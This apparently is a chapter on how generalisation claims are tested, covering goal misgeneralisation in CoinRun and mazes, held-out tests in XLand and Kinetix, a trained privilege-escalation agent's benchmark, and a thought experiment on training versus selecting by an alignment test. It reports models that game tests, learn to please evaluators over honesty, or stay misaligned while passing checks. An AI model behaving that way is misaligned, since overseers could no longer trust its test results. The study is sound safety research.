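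The choice of baseline also affects whether a result counts as goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires low reward but does not specify how low. If ignoring the coin already earns 55%, a score of 59% is close to the bottom of the useful range, even though it looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 100.

Armstrong and colleagues were promoting a proprietary method, ACE, which forms several guesses about what the reward was for. After a person chose between two of these guesses, the ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. It beat the baseline by 16.20 points, more than four times the ordinary agent's margin. However, unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent had also explored 50 levels with moved coins and practised on such levels for another 100,000 time steps, using its own estimate of the reward.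 The comparison shows that such practice can help even without the true reward, but it doesn't show that ACE generalises better from the original levels alone.

### Moving the coin during training

An obvious remedy is to move the coin during training as well. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different proportions of the levels. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further.

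Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. They trained agents with the coin placed randomly in the last part of the level and tested them with coins in other ranges, averaging over ten training runs and 1,000 attempts. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

These two results support different claims. In the 2% experiment, a few of the training levels were like those in the test, so the test was a held-in check that gave more weight to a rare part of the family. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, no training level had a coin in the first 80% of its length, so the agents' success supports a generalisation claim about the coin's horizontal position.

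Other games need more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze with a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

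Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels penalise an agent for pursuing the wrong goal, and that scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

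$$\text{best average score} - \text{its average score} \le \alpha.$$

Training that only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average score can produce this agent if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The result shows only that this failure is possible.

The numbers from CoinRun illustrate how little ignoring the coin can lower an agent's average success rate. Suppose an agent solves 98% of ordinary levels but gets only 55% of moved coins, and the coin moves in 2% of levels. Its average success rate is about 97.1%, less than one point below that of an agent that solves 98% of both kinds. A fresh in-family test that reports only the average could easily miss the problem. The developers would need to score the levels with moved coins separately, which they can do only if they already suspect that the coin's position matters.

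Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the proportion of informative levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten in three maze games. Agents trained in the ordinary way on random levels learned the wrong goal until informative levels made up about 10% of training in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun would therefore not be enough in every game.

### What a wider family leaves open

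Moving the coin removes the ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level, but the agent may still rely on something else that never changes. Langosco and colleagues showed this by training an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then offering it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Neither the random placement nor the training reward determined whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

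Developers may not think of the relevant feature as something they could vary. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a game where it collects apples for reward and picks up shields for protection from monsters. The training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes, because their training included some time without monsters.

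Shah and colleagues also imagine an AI assistant that learned to arrange social events before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its user always met friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" led to the same bookings. Many features of the training situation always stay fixed like this, and Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can anticipate all the relevant ones.

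An algorithm can do part of the search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used methods that favour training levels with high *regret*, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on that level. An agent that ignores moved cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so it trains on more of them. In the game where the cheese is usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure when only 1% of levels were informative, but ordinary training did not. If training brings the agent's worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average score is mathematically guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels.

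The guarantee covers only the levels that the system can generate, and it assumes that the reward is correct on all of them. When no informative level had been generated, a method that could only replay earlier levels had no informative level to replay, but one that could edit levels still worked if its edits could create informative ones. In practice, the methods also have to estimate the best possible score. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, bad estimates made one regret-based method do worse than ordinary random training. With such methods, developers have less need to know which levels matter, but they still have to build a generator that can produce those levels.

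### From examples to predictions

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail, so they show little about how common the problem is. They asked for more systematic work, and some has since appeared. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes. Some agents learned one target and others learned two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, half of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

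The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent prefers object $A$ to object $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

The model correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the pairs they had left out when fitting the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour, although Langosco and colleagues' maze agent had favoured colour. A preference learned in the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young also developed a way to predict preferences from an agent's training history. This could help developers decide which outside tests to run, but the evidence so far comes only from simple mazes.

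Researchers have also built language models that fail in this way. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. At first it took each role about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 0.40 to 0, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. A held-in check using label A would have shown only the improvement.

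They explain the change with a simplified model in which training adjusts the weights $w_i$ of several fixed ways of behaving. The average reward is

$$J = \sum_i w_i r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the average reward of behaviour $i$ on the training tasks. What a behaviour does on other tasks does not enter the formula. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, training increases whatever advantage one had at the start. By analogy, even a slight initial tendency to run right could win over a tendency to seek the coin. But a real network also changes the behaviours themselves, so this is at most a partial explanation of CoinRun.

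Another of their experiments bears on widening the family after each failure. They built a model that responded to year labels. After training on tasks from 2025, it did well on those but badly on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 fixed its performance on those, but it did as badly as before on tasks from 2027. Barzdukas and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose, so the experiment shows that repeated widening can fail, not that it usually does.

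The same ambiguity can arise when people train a system to be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines environments in which two goals lead to the same behaviour during training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in them may produce the wrong goal. In one application, an agent learns from an evaluator's feedback. Even if the evaluator is right in every training case, the agent may learn to predict the evaluator's judgement instead of to be honest, and these two goals lead to different behaviour only when the evaluator makes a mistake.

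More detailed feedback does not necessarily remove the ambiguity. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of language-model agents, considers reward models that grade each step of a model's reasoning. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics, where they help catch errors checkable one step at a time. According to the review, this evidence does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. In CoinRun, too, every step towards the end of the level would have looked correct.

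## XLand and Kinetix and their hand-made tests

A method can fit one environment too closely even when no test item enters the training data. In 2011, Whiteson and colleagues described how reinforcement learning researchers adjust a method until it does well in an environment, leaving it suited to that environment and little else. They proposed tuning on some environments and testing on others. If all the environments come from one generator, though, this is still a fresh in-family test.

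In XLand and Kinetix, agents trained on huge numbers of generated tasks and were then tested on tasks that people had designed by hand. The generator may also be able to produce a hand-made task, so the task may belong to the training family even though it looks like a case from outside it. If the generator can produce the task, how often it does so matters.

### Worlds, games and co-players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D playground built at DeepMind. Each task combines a world, a game and, usually, some co-players. The world is the starting layout of ramps, floors at different heights, coloured objects and players. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three.

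Each player in XLand has a goal made from simple relations, such as holding an object, seeing a player or touching a floor of a certain colour. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is to stay out of the opponent's sight. An agent can observe only its own goal. An episode lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns one point for each step on which its goal holds. The other players are also programs, which may stand still, act at random or play well.

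XLand contains more than $10^{37}$ two-player games, so a randomly drawn game will almost certainly be new to the agent. That a game is new therefore shows little about how different it is from the games in training.

### What the training left out

The XLand test set combines 1,678 world-game pairs with each of seven co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. A separate validation set has 2,900 world-game pairs. The same procedure generated both sets, except that the validation set left out all worlds and games "within a certain distance" of the test set. The paper's appendix doesn't specify this distance. It describes only how the researchers made collections of unique games and unique worlds, and divided each collection between the two sets.

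The software generated training tasks in much the same way as validation tasks. It rejected any world or game that matched one in the test or validation set, and for games it also counted matches that appeared only after swapping the objects' colours. This stops an agent from memorising a test game in another colour scheme. But the rule as the appendix describes it would allow a training game that differs from a test game by a single condition. The 11,746 tasks are therefore a large and careful test on new worlds and games from the same family as those used in training.

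The co-players were less familiar. Two of the seven stood still or acted at random, as some training partners did. The other five came from earlier phases of the project, and the agent had not trained with them. Its skilled training partners were earlier generations of itself.

Stooke and colleagues used validation scores to guide training. They trained several agents side by side, compared their scores regularly, and when one agent clearly beat another, replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one. They also trained five generations in succession, using the best agent of each generation to teach the next. They do not say in the paper whether they chose the best agent by validation or test scores. If they used test scores, the test set played a small part in development.

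Finally, the researchers wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. They kept these out of training and both generated sets.

### Scores on generated and hand-made tasks

Raw scores from different games are hard to compare, because an agent can reach some goals in seconds and needs most of the episode for others. Stooke and colleagues therefore divided the agent's score on each game by the best score that a mixture of trained agents had reached. A result of 100% means the agent matched this reference, not that it played perfectly, so results above 100% are possible.

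| Measure on the test set | After two generations | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one point | 91% | 95% |
| Median score relative to the reference | 79% | 112% |
| 10th-percentile score relative to the reference | 23% | 82% |

The large rise at the 10th percentile shows that the agent improved on its weakest games as well as its typical ones. Earning at least one point in 900 steps is much easier. The researchers examined the 5% of tasks where the final agent earned nothing and concluded that no human could solve them either. Many required the agent to make an opponent hold an object or go to a particular floor. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers judged these tasks impossible only after the agent had failed them.

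One hand-made task was a solvable version of the same challenge. The agent had to get a co-player onto a particular floor, and the co-player was programmed to follow the agent. The agent never succeeded without extra training on the task, but learned to after about 30 minutes of it. Before that, it lacked a skill that the unsolvable test tasks could not measure.

The final agent averaged 585 points across all 42 hand-made tasks. No agent can score more than 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible score. On the subset that the researchers later used for extra training, it scored 39% of the maximum, while new agents trained for 30 minutes on each task scored 9%. The gap between 65% and 39% shows how much the average depends on which tasks the designers include.

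### Tasks the generator could not make

According to Stooke and colleagues, many of the hand-made tasks either lie outside the training distribution or pose challenges that are extremely rare in generated tasks. A single average over all 42 tasks combines both kinds. Evidence that the agent's behaviour extends beyond the generator has to come from tasks the generator could not have made, and the results on those were mixed.

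In one such task, the agent had to get near a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, a layout that could not occur in a training world. In the episode the paper describes, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply move things around when it doesn't know what to do. The agent solved a problem it could not have practised, but one episode doesn't show how often it would succeed, and the agent failed on tasks that required several ramps.

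The agent also failed in a hand-made world where a chasm separated it from its target. It fell in and stayed there. Every pit in the training worlds had a way out, so a fall during training could delay the agent but not trap it.

A larger experiment changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which never happened in training. Over 500 tasks with simple goals, the agent did almost exactly as well as when the researchers also reset its memory at the change. This is stronger evidence than the ramp episode because it covers many tasks and has a matching control. But the co-players stood still throughout, so the experiment shows little about how the agent handles a changed goal in competitive games.

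The hide and seek results support a narrower claim, that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar goals. The combination of hiding and seeking was new to the agent, but it had practised seeing another player while that player pursued some other goal. The researchers took 13 versions of the agent saved at successive points in training and played every pairing on 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, though they had never trained against one another.

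### Hand-made levels inside the training family

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue shape without touching a red one, and the agent controls all the motors and thrusters. These parts can make a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander. The researchers trained agents on random levels and tested them on 74 levels designed by hand.

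*Kinetix* states that the agent does not train on the 74 hand-made levels, but that these levels lie inside the *support* of the training distribution, which is roughly everything the distribution can produce. The test battery is therefore kept out of training, but every level in it belongs to the same family of worlds as the training levels.

Matthews and colleagues trained agents separately on small, medium and large levels, and tested each on hand-made levels of the same size.

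| Level size | Parts, including four fixed walls | Results on hand-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7 shapes, 1 joint, 1 thruster | Soon beat random actions and solved most levels |
| Medium | 9 shapes, 2 joints, 2 thrusters | Solved a number of levels, but a smaller share |
| Large | 16 shapes, 6 joints, 2 thrusters | Improved slowly and unevenly |

Kinetix also reports a held-in check on 1,000 random levels of each size. Success rates rose steadily, even though some of those levels may have been impossible. Training was therefore improving performance on large random levels while progress on the large hand-made ones was slow. On a few hand-made levels, success fell during training.

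The way the researchers chose training levels mattered a great deal. Most random levels are either trivial or unsolvable, so their main method regularly tried out 12,288 of them and kept the 1,024 with the highest value of

$$p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. The value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never does. Agents trained this way did better on the hand-made levels of every size than agents trained on unselected random levels. On large levels, the agents without selection did worse than random actions. Both methods drew from the same generator, so what it could produce was the same in each case. The methods differed in how often the agent practised on each kind of level.

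### Possible but almost never seen

Suppose one random level in $1/q$ is of a certain kind. The chance that at least one level of this kind appears in $N$ draws is

$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-qN}.$$

In an invented example, a generator produces a working car facing a ramp only if ten independent choices all turn out right, each with probability one in ten. The probability of generating such a level is then $q = 10^{-10}$, and the chance that 50 million generated levels include one is about 0.5%. The level is inside the support, but the agent has almost certainly never met anything like it.

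As with the open halls in the maze example, a held-in check provides little assurance about such rare cases. Let $r$ be the agent's failure rate on the rare kind and $R_P$ its failure rate over the whole training distribution. The rare kind contributes $qr$ to $R_P$, so

$$r \le \frac{R_P}{q}.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, showing that $r$ is below 10% by this argument requires showing that $R_P$ is below one in ten million. By the $3/n$ rule for a test without failures, the developers would need about 30 million successful runs in a row. If the generator cannot make a case, $q$ is zero and there is no bound. Being inside the support is therefore an advantage in principle, but it has no practical value for very rare cases.

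Selecting levels by $p(1-p)$ can make a rare kind of level even rarer in training. In Car-Ramp, a hand-made Kinetix level, a car must first move away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. The general agent solved it about 5% of the time without practice. A similar random level generated at that stage would have scored about 0.048, compared with 0.25 for a level that the agent solves half the time, so it probably would not have been selected.

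Car-Ramp also shows that practice on other levels can help with a level the agent has not seen. An agent trained only on Car-Ramp for a billion steps never reached the goal, while the general agent could solve it reliably after a little extra training. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 levels. Only the general agent's 5% success rate before the extra training measures generalisation to an unseen level, because the extra training was on Car-Ramp itself.

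Whether a hand-made level is new in practice therefore depends on how often the agent has trained on something similar. Developers could estimate this by drawing a large sample of levels from the generator and measuring how far each hand-made level is from its nearest match, much as Singh measured the distance from test images to training images. They would still have to decide which differences matter, because two cars with slightly different wheels may need the same actions, while moving a ramp a short distance may make a jump impossible.

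Hand-made levels can also be easier than random ones. In another Kinetix experiment, the agent had to steer a machine underneath a target that it could not reach. It did very well with a hand-designed car and a machine driven by thrusters, and slightly less well with a snake. With random machines made of three shapes, the target's position had a weaker effect on where the machine went. This may be because some random machines are difficult for anyone to control.

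### Scores that influenced Kinetix

Matthews and colleagues used the 74 held-out levels in some development decisions. They tested two ways of choosing training levels, PLR and ACCEL, against random choice on the medium and large hand-made levels. Neither was clearly better, so they dropped both. They also trained separate agents on all 74 levels to compare ways of presenting the level and controlling the motors, and took the results as support for the formats they had chosen. The paper lists its other training settings but doesn't explain how the researchers chose them.

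The general agent never trained on the hand-made levels, and the researchers report only a few such comparisons, so any resulting bias is probably small. XLand's setup was better in this respect because its validation set could guide development while the test set stayed separate, provided its researchers did not pick the best agents by their test scores.

### Withholding the factor a claim is about

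Both projects support the claim that agents trained on generated tasks can solve some tasks people find meaningful within the same simulator. They provide no evidence about other simulators. All XLand tasks share the same controls and rules of movement, and their objects behave in similar ways. Kinetix includes walking and hopping robots modelled on those in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, but Matthews and colleagues point out that these are reconstructions in Kinetix. An agent that learns to walk in Kinetix might fall over in MuJoCo.

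To support a claim that some factor doesn't matter, a test has to include values of that factor that the training left out. Moving the coin in CoinRun did this for the coin's position. The same principle gives different tests for different claims about XLand and Kinetix:

| Claim | What to leave out of training |
|---|---|
| The agent can play against unfamiliar opponents | The test co-players |
| The agent can combine familiar goals in new ways | The chosen combinations, but not their parts |
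| The agent can control more complex machines | All levels above a certain size |
| The agent can cope with different physics | Every task from the second simulator |

If pairs of a game and a world were held out at random, nearly every game and world would still appear in training, just as the same performances appeared on both sides of the split in Meiklejohn's audio project. XLand avoided this by dividing the games and worlds between the training and test sets before pairing them.

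Matthews and colleagues found that agents trained on medium or large Kinetix levels could solve some of the small hand-made ones. This is some evidence of transfer between sizes, but a claim about more complex machines would require training agents on small levels and testing them on large ones.

Tests of robots need to separate different kinds of change even more carefully. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, distinguishes changes in the task, the environment and the robot's body. A robot may recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it, and one arm may be unable to reach a position that another reaches easily. Changing one factor at a time makes it easier to tell which change caused a failure, while changing several together tests whether the robot can cope with the combination.

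A robot can also handle new shapes well but fail on new materials. Depth cameras often misread transparent objects, and Gao and colleagues describe a system called ClearGrasp that fills in the missing depth. With it, a two-fingered gripper's success rate on transparent objects rose from 12% to 72%. A test battery of opaque objects would not have revealed the original problem, however unusual their shapes.

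Some robot experiments do test a skill on a body, or under physics, that was not used in training. UMI on Legs, another system in the survey, transferred a skill learned for an arm on a fixed base to a four-legged robot without retraining. A separate controller translated the arm's intended movements for the new body, so the result is evidence about the skill and the controller working together. Researchers have also trained a walking controller in simulation and run it on a real four-legged robot over terrain it had not encountered. Behaviour can therefore carry over from a simulator to the physical world, but it took a test on a physical robot to show this.

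ARC-AGI-3, a recent game benchmark, withholds the game mechanics, so success on it would support a broader claim than success on new levels of a known game.

Robotics researchers now also use Kinetix to study delay, because a real robot keeps moving while its software works out the next action. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison of several control methods with delays of up to 20 control steps. The performance of one method, VLASH, depended on the range of delays it was trained on. A test within that range is a held-in check for delay, and a claim about longer delays needs a test outside the range.

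Another method, A2C2, corrects each planned action using the latest observation. Its success rate was 23 percentage points higher than an earlier method's on twelve Kinetix tasks, but only 7 points higher on LIBERO Spatial, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A2C2 did better in both simulators, but nobody could have predicted the size of its advantage on the robot-arm tasks from the Kinetix result alone.

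## A security agent and its reserved benchmark

Developers need a score to choose between reward functions, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training). *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a language model's performance often fluctuates during reinforcement learning, so developers have to pick a checkpoint, and that suitable held-out data for this may be expensive or unavailable. Developers whose only score comes from the test battery will use it for these choices, as the Kinetix researchers did when they compared training methods on their hand-made levels. A held-in check gives developers another score to use.

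Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, used the two kinds of test for different purposes. They trained a small language model on one security task, gaining administrator access to a Linux computer from an ordinary user account. Software checks whether each attempt succeeds. The main measure is the share of attempts that succeed within 20 rounds, where a round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the figures below come from a later revision.

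### Separate pools for training and for choosing

Ten generators produce the training scenarios. Each plants one kind of weakness in a simulated computer and fills in details such as usernames, passwords and file locations at random. The same generators produce the procedural holdout, but draw its details from separate lists. For one kind of weakness, for example, the training scenarios use 24 programs and the holdout uses three others. An audit found no overlap between the lists. An agent that had only memorised which programs to look for would therefore fail on the holdout. The holdout is still a held-in check because it contains the same kinds of weakness as the training scenarios.

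The final test is a benchmark of 12 fixed scenarios from earlier work by two of the same researchers. The researchers removed the benchmark's passwords, programs and file paths from the generators' lists, then scanned every training example for them and found none. One of the benchmark's families of weakness involves Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers. The researchers also left that family out of both training and the holdout.

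| Test cases | Relation to the training scenarios | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural holdout | Same ten generators, separate lists of details | Choosing between versions |
| Ten benchmark scenarios | Same kinds of weakness, none of the same details | Final evaluation |
| One benchmark scenario | No direct counterpart in training | Final evaluation |
| Docker scenario | Whole family withheld | Final evaluation |

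Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated successful attempts by a larger model. Normann and colleagues compared six ways of preparing those examples, which differed in how much of the larger model's reasoning they kept and whether the larger model had seen the solution. They trained a model on each version and ran it 500 times on the holdout. Success rates ranged from 51.4% to 73.2%, and they kept the one that scored highest.

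The second stage was reinforcement learning with four reward functions. The researchers trained with each for 1,000 steps and ran 100 holdout attempts every 100 steps. A reward with a bonus for finishing in few rounds and one with a bonus for using little computing time tied at 90% success within 20 rounds. With 60 rounds allowed, the computing-time reward led by 92% to 90%. It also held up better by the end of training, so the researchers chose its checkpoint from step 300. They based one decision, the learning rate for this stage, on success in the training scenarios instead of the holdout attempts.

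The 90% is the highest of 40 scores, each from only 100 attempts, so it is probably partly luck. On the first tie-breaker, the tied rewards differed by two attempts. This would be a serious problem if the 90% were the paper's evidence of generalisation, but the researchers used it only to help them choose.

The holdout also revealed overfitting that the training scenarios did not show. Success on the training scenarios stayed high until the end with all four rewards, while success on the holdout fell. It fell from 90% to 87% with the chosen reward and from 90% to 75% with the bonus for finishing in few rounds. Normann and colleagues suggest that this bonus encouraged agents to try familiar solutions before looking for evidence that those solutions applied.

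### What the benchmark showed

After fixing these choices, the researchers ran each version ten times on each of the 12 benchmark scenarios.

| Version | Procedural holdout | Static benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 40.8% (49 of 120) |
| After imitation | 73.2% (366 of 500) | 79.2% (95 of 120) |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% (90 of 100) | 93.3% (112 of 120) |

The final agent succeeded in all 100 attempts at the ten scenarios from familiar families. It also solved the scenario without a direct counterpart every time, but the untrained model did too, so that result is no evidence of transfer. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at the withheld Docker scenario. Normann and colleagues use the holdout results only to justify their choices of training method. They conclude from the benchmark that "transfer holds within families, not across".

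The first half of that conclusion is well supported, though with limited precision. The 100 successes came from running ten scenarios ten times each. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate for further attempts at these same ten scenarios. For new scenarios from the same families, the sample size is closer to ten than to 100. Even if the ten were a random sample, an agent that fails on about 26% of such scenarios would still have a one-in-twenty chance of solving all ten.

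There is much less evidence for "not across". A success rate of 2 in 10 has a 95% interval from about 6% to 51%, and Normann and colleagues acknowledge that they withheld only one family. That family may also be unusually hard for a model of this size. Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times larger, solved the Docker scenario in all ten attempts without any of this training. The researchers take this as a sign that success there depends heavily on knowledge from earlier training.

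The overall 93.3% depends on the mix of scenarios. Ten of the 12 came from familiar families. If half the scenarios had come from families as hard for the agent as the Docker one, its average would have been 60%.

The benchmark also had some influence on development, not through its scores but because the researchers chose their ten generators to cover most of its kinds of weakness. In Chollet's terms, the scenarios were new to the agent but not to its developers. The result is therefore stronger evidence about preparing an agent for known kinds of weakness than about kinds its developers had not thought of.

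Later, the researchers ran the benchmark again with 240 attempts for each of three sets of instructions. With the original instructions, the final agent scored 90.0% and the untrained model 42.1%. With the other two, the agent scored 91.7% and 88.3%, while the untrained model dropped to 25.4% and 21.7%. The gain from training ranged from 48 to 67 percentage points, depending on the instructions. The researchers changed no model after seeing these results, so the second run did not compromise the first. If they used the results to improve the next version, the benchmark would no longer be held out for that version.

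### Training on a test, selecting by it and reading it

Developers train on a test when its items or scores change the model's weights. They select by a test when its score decides which version of the model they keep. They read a test when they record the score and change nothing. Normann and colleagues trained on generated scenarios, selected by the holdout and read the benchmark. Training on close imitations of a test, such as scenarios based on a blackmail test the model will later face, can have much the same effect as training on the test.

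An alignment researcher illustrated the difference in 2025 with a thought experiment. A team has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, one that has the goals its developers intended. Only 10% of the ideas work. The team has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

Suppose the team picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it at the end and throws it away if it fails, repeating this until a model passes. Out of 100 such models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned. In odds, Bayes' rule gives

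$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.$$

Suppose the team changes the training objective to penalise failing the test. The thought experiment assumes that a tiny change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned. Training will probably find that change. Nearly every model then passes, so a pass carries almost no information and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. The 10% is a judgement about what training would do, whereas the 50% follows from the stated assumptions.

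Selection works so well here because the team draws each idea at random and accepts the first one that passes. Real developers usually use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they keep the highest-scoring version. Their search is therefore somewhere between random drawing and training, and repeated selection can inflate a score considerably.

The same arithmetic shows why a second, reserved test is valuable. Once the team has used the first test to select a model, running it again adds nothing, because the model has already passed it. Suppose the team has a second test of the same quality, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. The odds that the model is aligned are even before the second test. A pass multiplies them by nine, which raises the probability to 90%. If the second test makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 50%. A reserved battery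 that closely resembles the held-in check is therefore much less useful than one that can fail in different ways.

### Objections to the thought experiment

The 50% depends on fairly generous numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 1% to 2%. Combining tests can help, but at that ratio the team would need seven tests with unrelated errors to raise the probability above 50%, and a single group's tests are unlikely to have unrelated errors.

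The ideas on the list may also succeed or fail together. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the thought experiment, argues that training runs will often be nearly identical. It adds that even very different ideas come from one community with shared blind spots. If so, each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than the team thought.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of alignment ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a team that keeps trying will eventually get a pass even if no ideas work. If some ideas work, 69% of passing models are aligned, and otherwise none are, so the team ends up with an aligned model about 35% of the time. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes,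 the chance that the eleventh is aligned is only about 19%. Developers should therefore report the number of failures before a pass.

The reply also disputes that training on a test is always worse than selecting by it. Training may make the test less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models, especially if it begins before a model can game the test. If it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the team would be better off than with selection, even if the test had become useless. It would also save training runs, since selection needs between five and six on average in the original example. But a team that has trained on its only test can't tell whether the share rose. Some alignment researchers therefore favour training on almost none of their tests, selecting by some, and reserving the best ones to check whether the whole effort has failed.

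### Training on part of a test suite

Language researchers studied training on tests before the current generation of agents. A *behavioural test suite* checks specific abilities with short, controlled examples. For instance, a program that labels sentences as positive or negative should label "The movie was not good" as negative, and its answer should not change if a name in a sentence changes from Mary to Maria. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) asked what happens when developers train on such a suite to fix the failures it reveals.

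The researchers used test suites for three tasks: judging sentiment, recognising when two questions mean the same thing, and finding answers in a passage. Each suite groups individual abilities into broader classes such as negation or fairness. The researchers trained models on part of a suite, then tested them on new examples of the same abilities, or on an ability, a whole class or a type of test that they had left out of training. Some types of test specify the correct answer, while others only require the answer to stay the same, or to shift in a certain direction, when the text changes.

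The scores below combine the pass rate on the suite with performance on ordinary data for the task, and average over several training methods.

| Task | One ability left out | Whole class left out | Type of test left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 86.0 | 78.2 | 69.5 |
| Matching questions | 75.0 | 72.2 | 71.6 |
| Finding answers | 49.2 | 46.7 | 43.5 |

In every task, the average score fell as the left-out material became less like the training material. Scores were higher on new examples of familiar abilities than in any of the three left-out conditions, so a team that split the suite at random would have overestimated what its training had achieved. In the sentiment task, 20 of 24 combinations of method and training data still beat the untreated model on left-out classes, but in the answer-finding task none did so by a significant margin.

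Some models passed the tests without learning the task. Luz de Araujo and Roth trained one sentiment model only on tests that compare its answers before and after a change to the text. A model that always gives the same answer passes most of these tests. The trained model labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, when 47% were. On the suite's own examples with known answers, it labelled only 0.3% negative, when 43% were. This is a small, real example of the kind of gaming described in the thought experiment. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data largely prevented the failure on ordinary data.

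A close relative of a training item can also be a harder test than a more distant one. The question-matching suite tests whether a model recognises that swapping the names in "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" keeps the meaning, and that swapping them in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes it. A model trained on only one of these abilities tends to give the same answer for both, because the sentences look alike. When the researchers left the whole class out of training, the model could not learn that shortcut and sometimes did better.

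### A holdout opened once

A test that a team scores only once can still consist of the same kinds of cases the team used in development. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, built programs that use the first few passes over the data to predict how well a neural network will turn out. They collected 23,788 training runs, covering three types of network on each of two image datasets. Before developing any predictor, they set aside 20% of the configurations for each combination of network type and dataset. They compared methods on the other 80% and scored the reserved 20% at the end.

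Predictors based on the first five passes explained 92% to 99% of the variation in final accuracy on the frozen runs. Selection did not inflate this result. However, the frozen runs came from the same sweep of settings as the other runs, and Naik and colleagues point out that some were probably very close to runs used in development.

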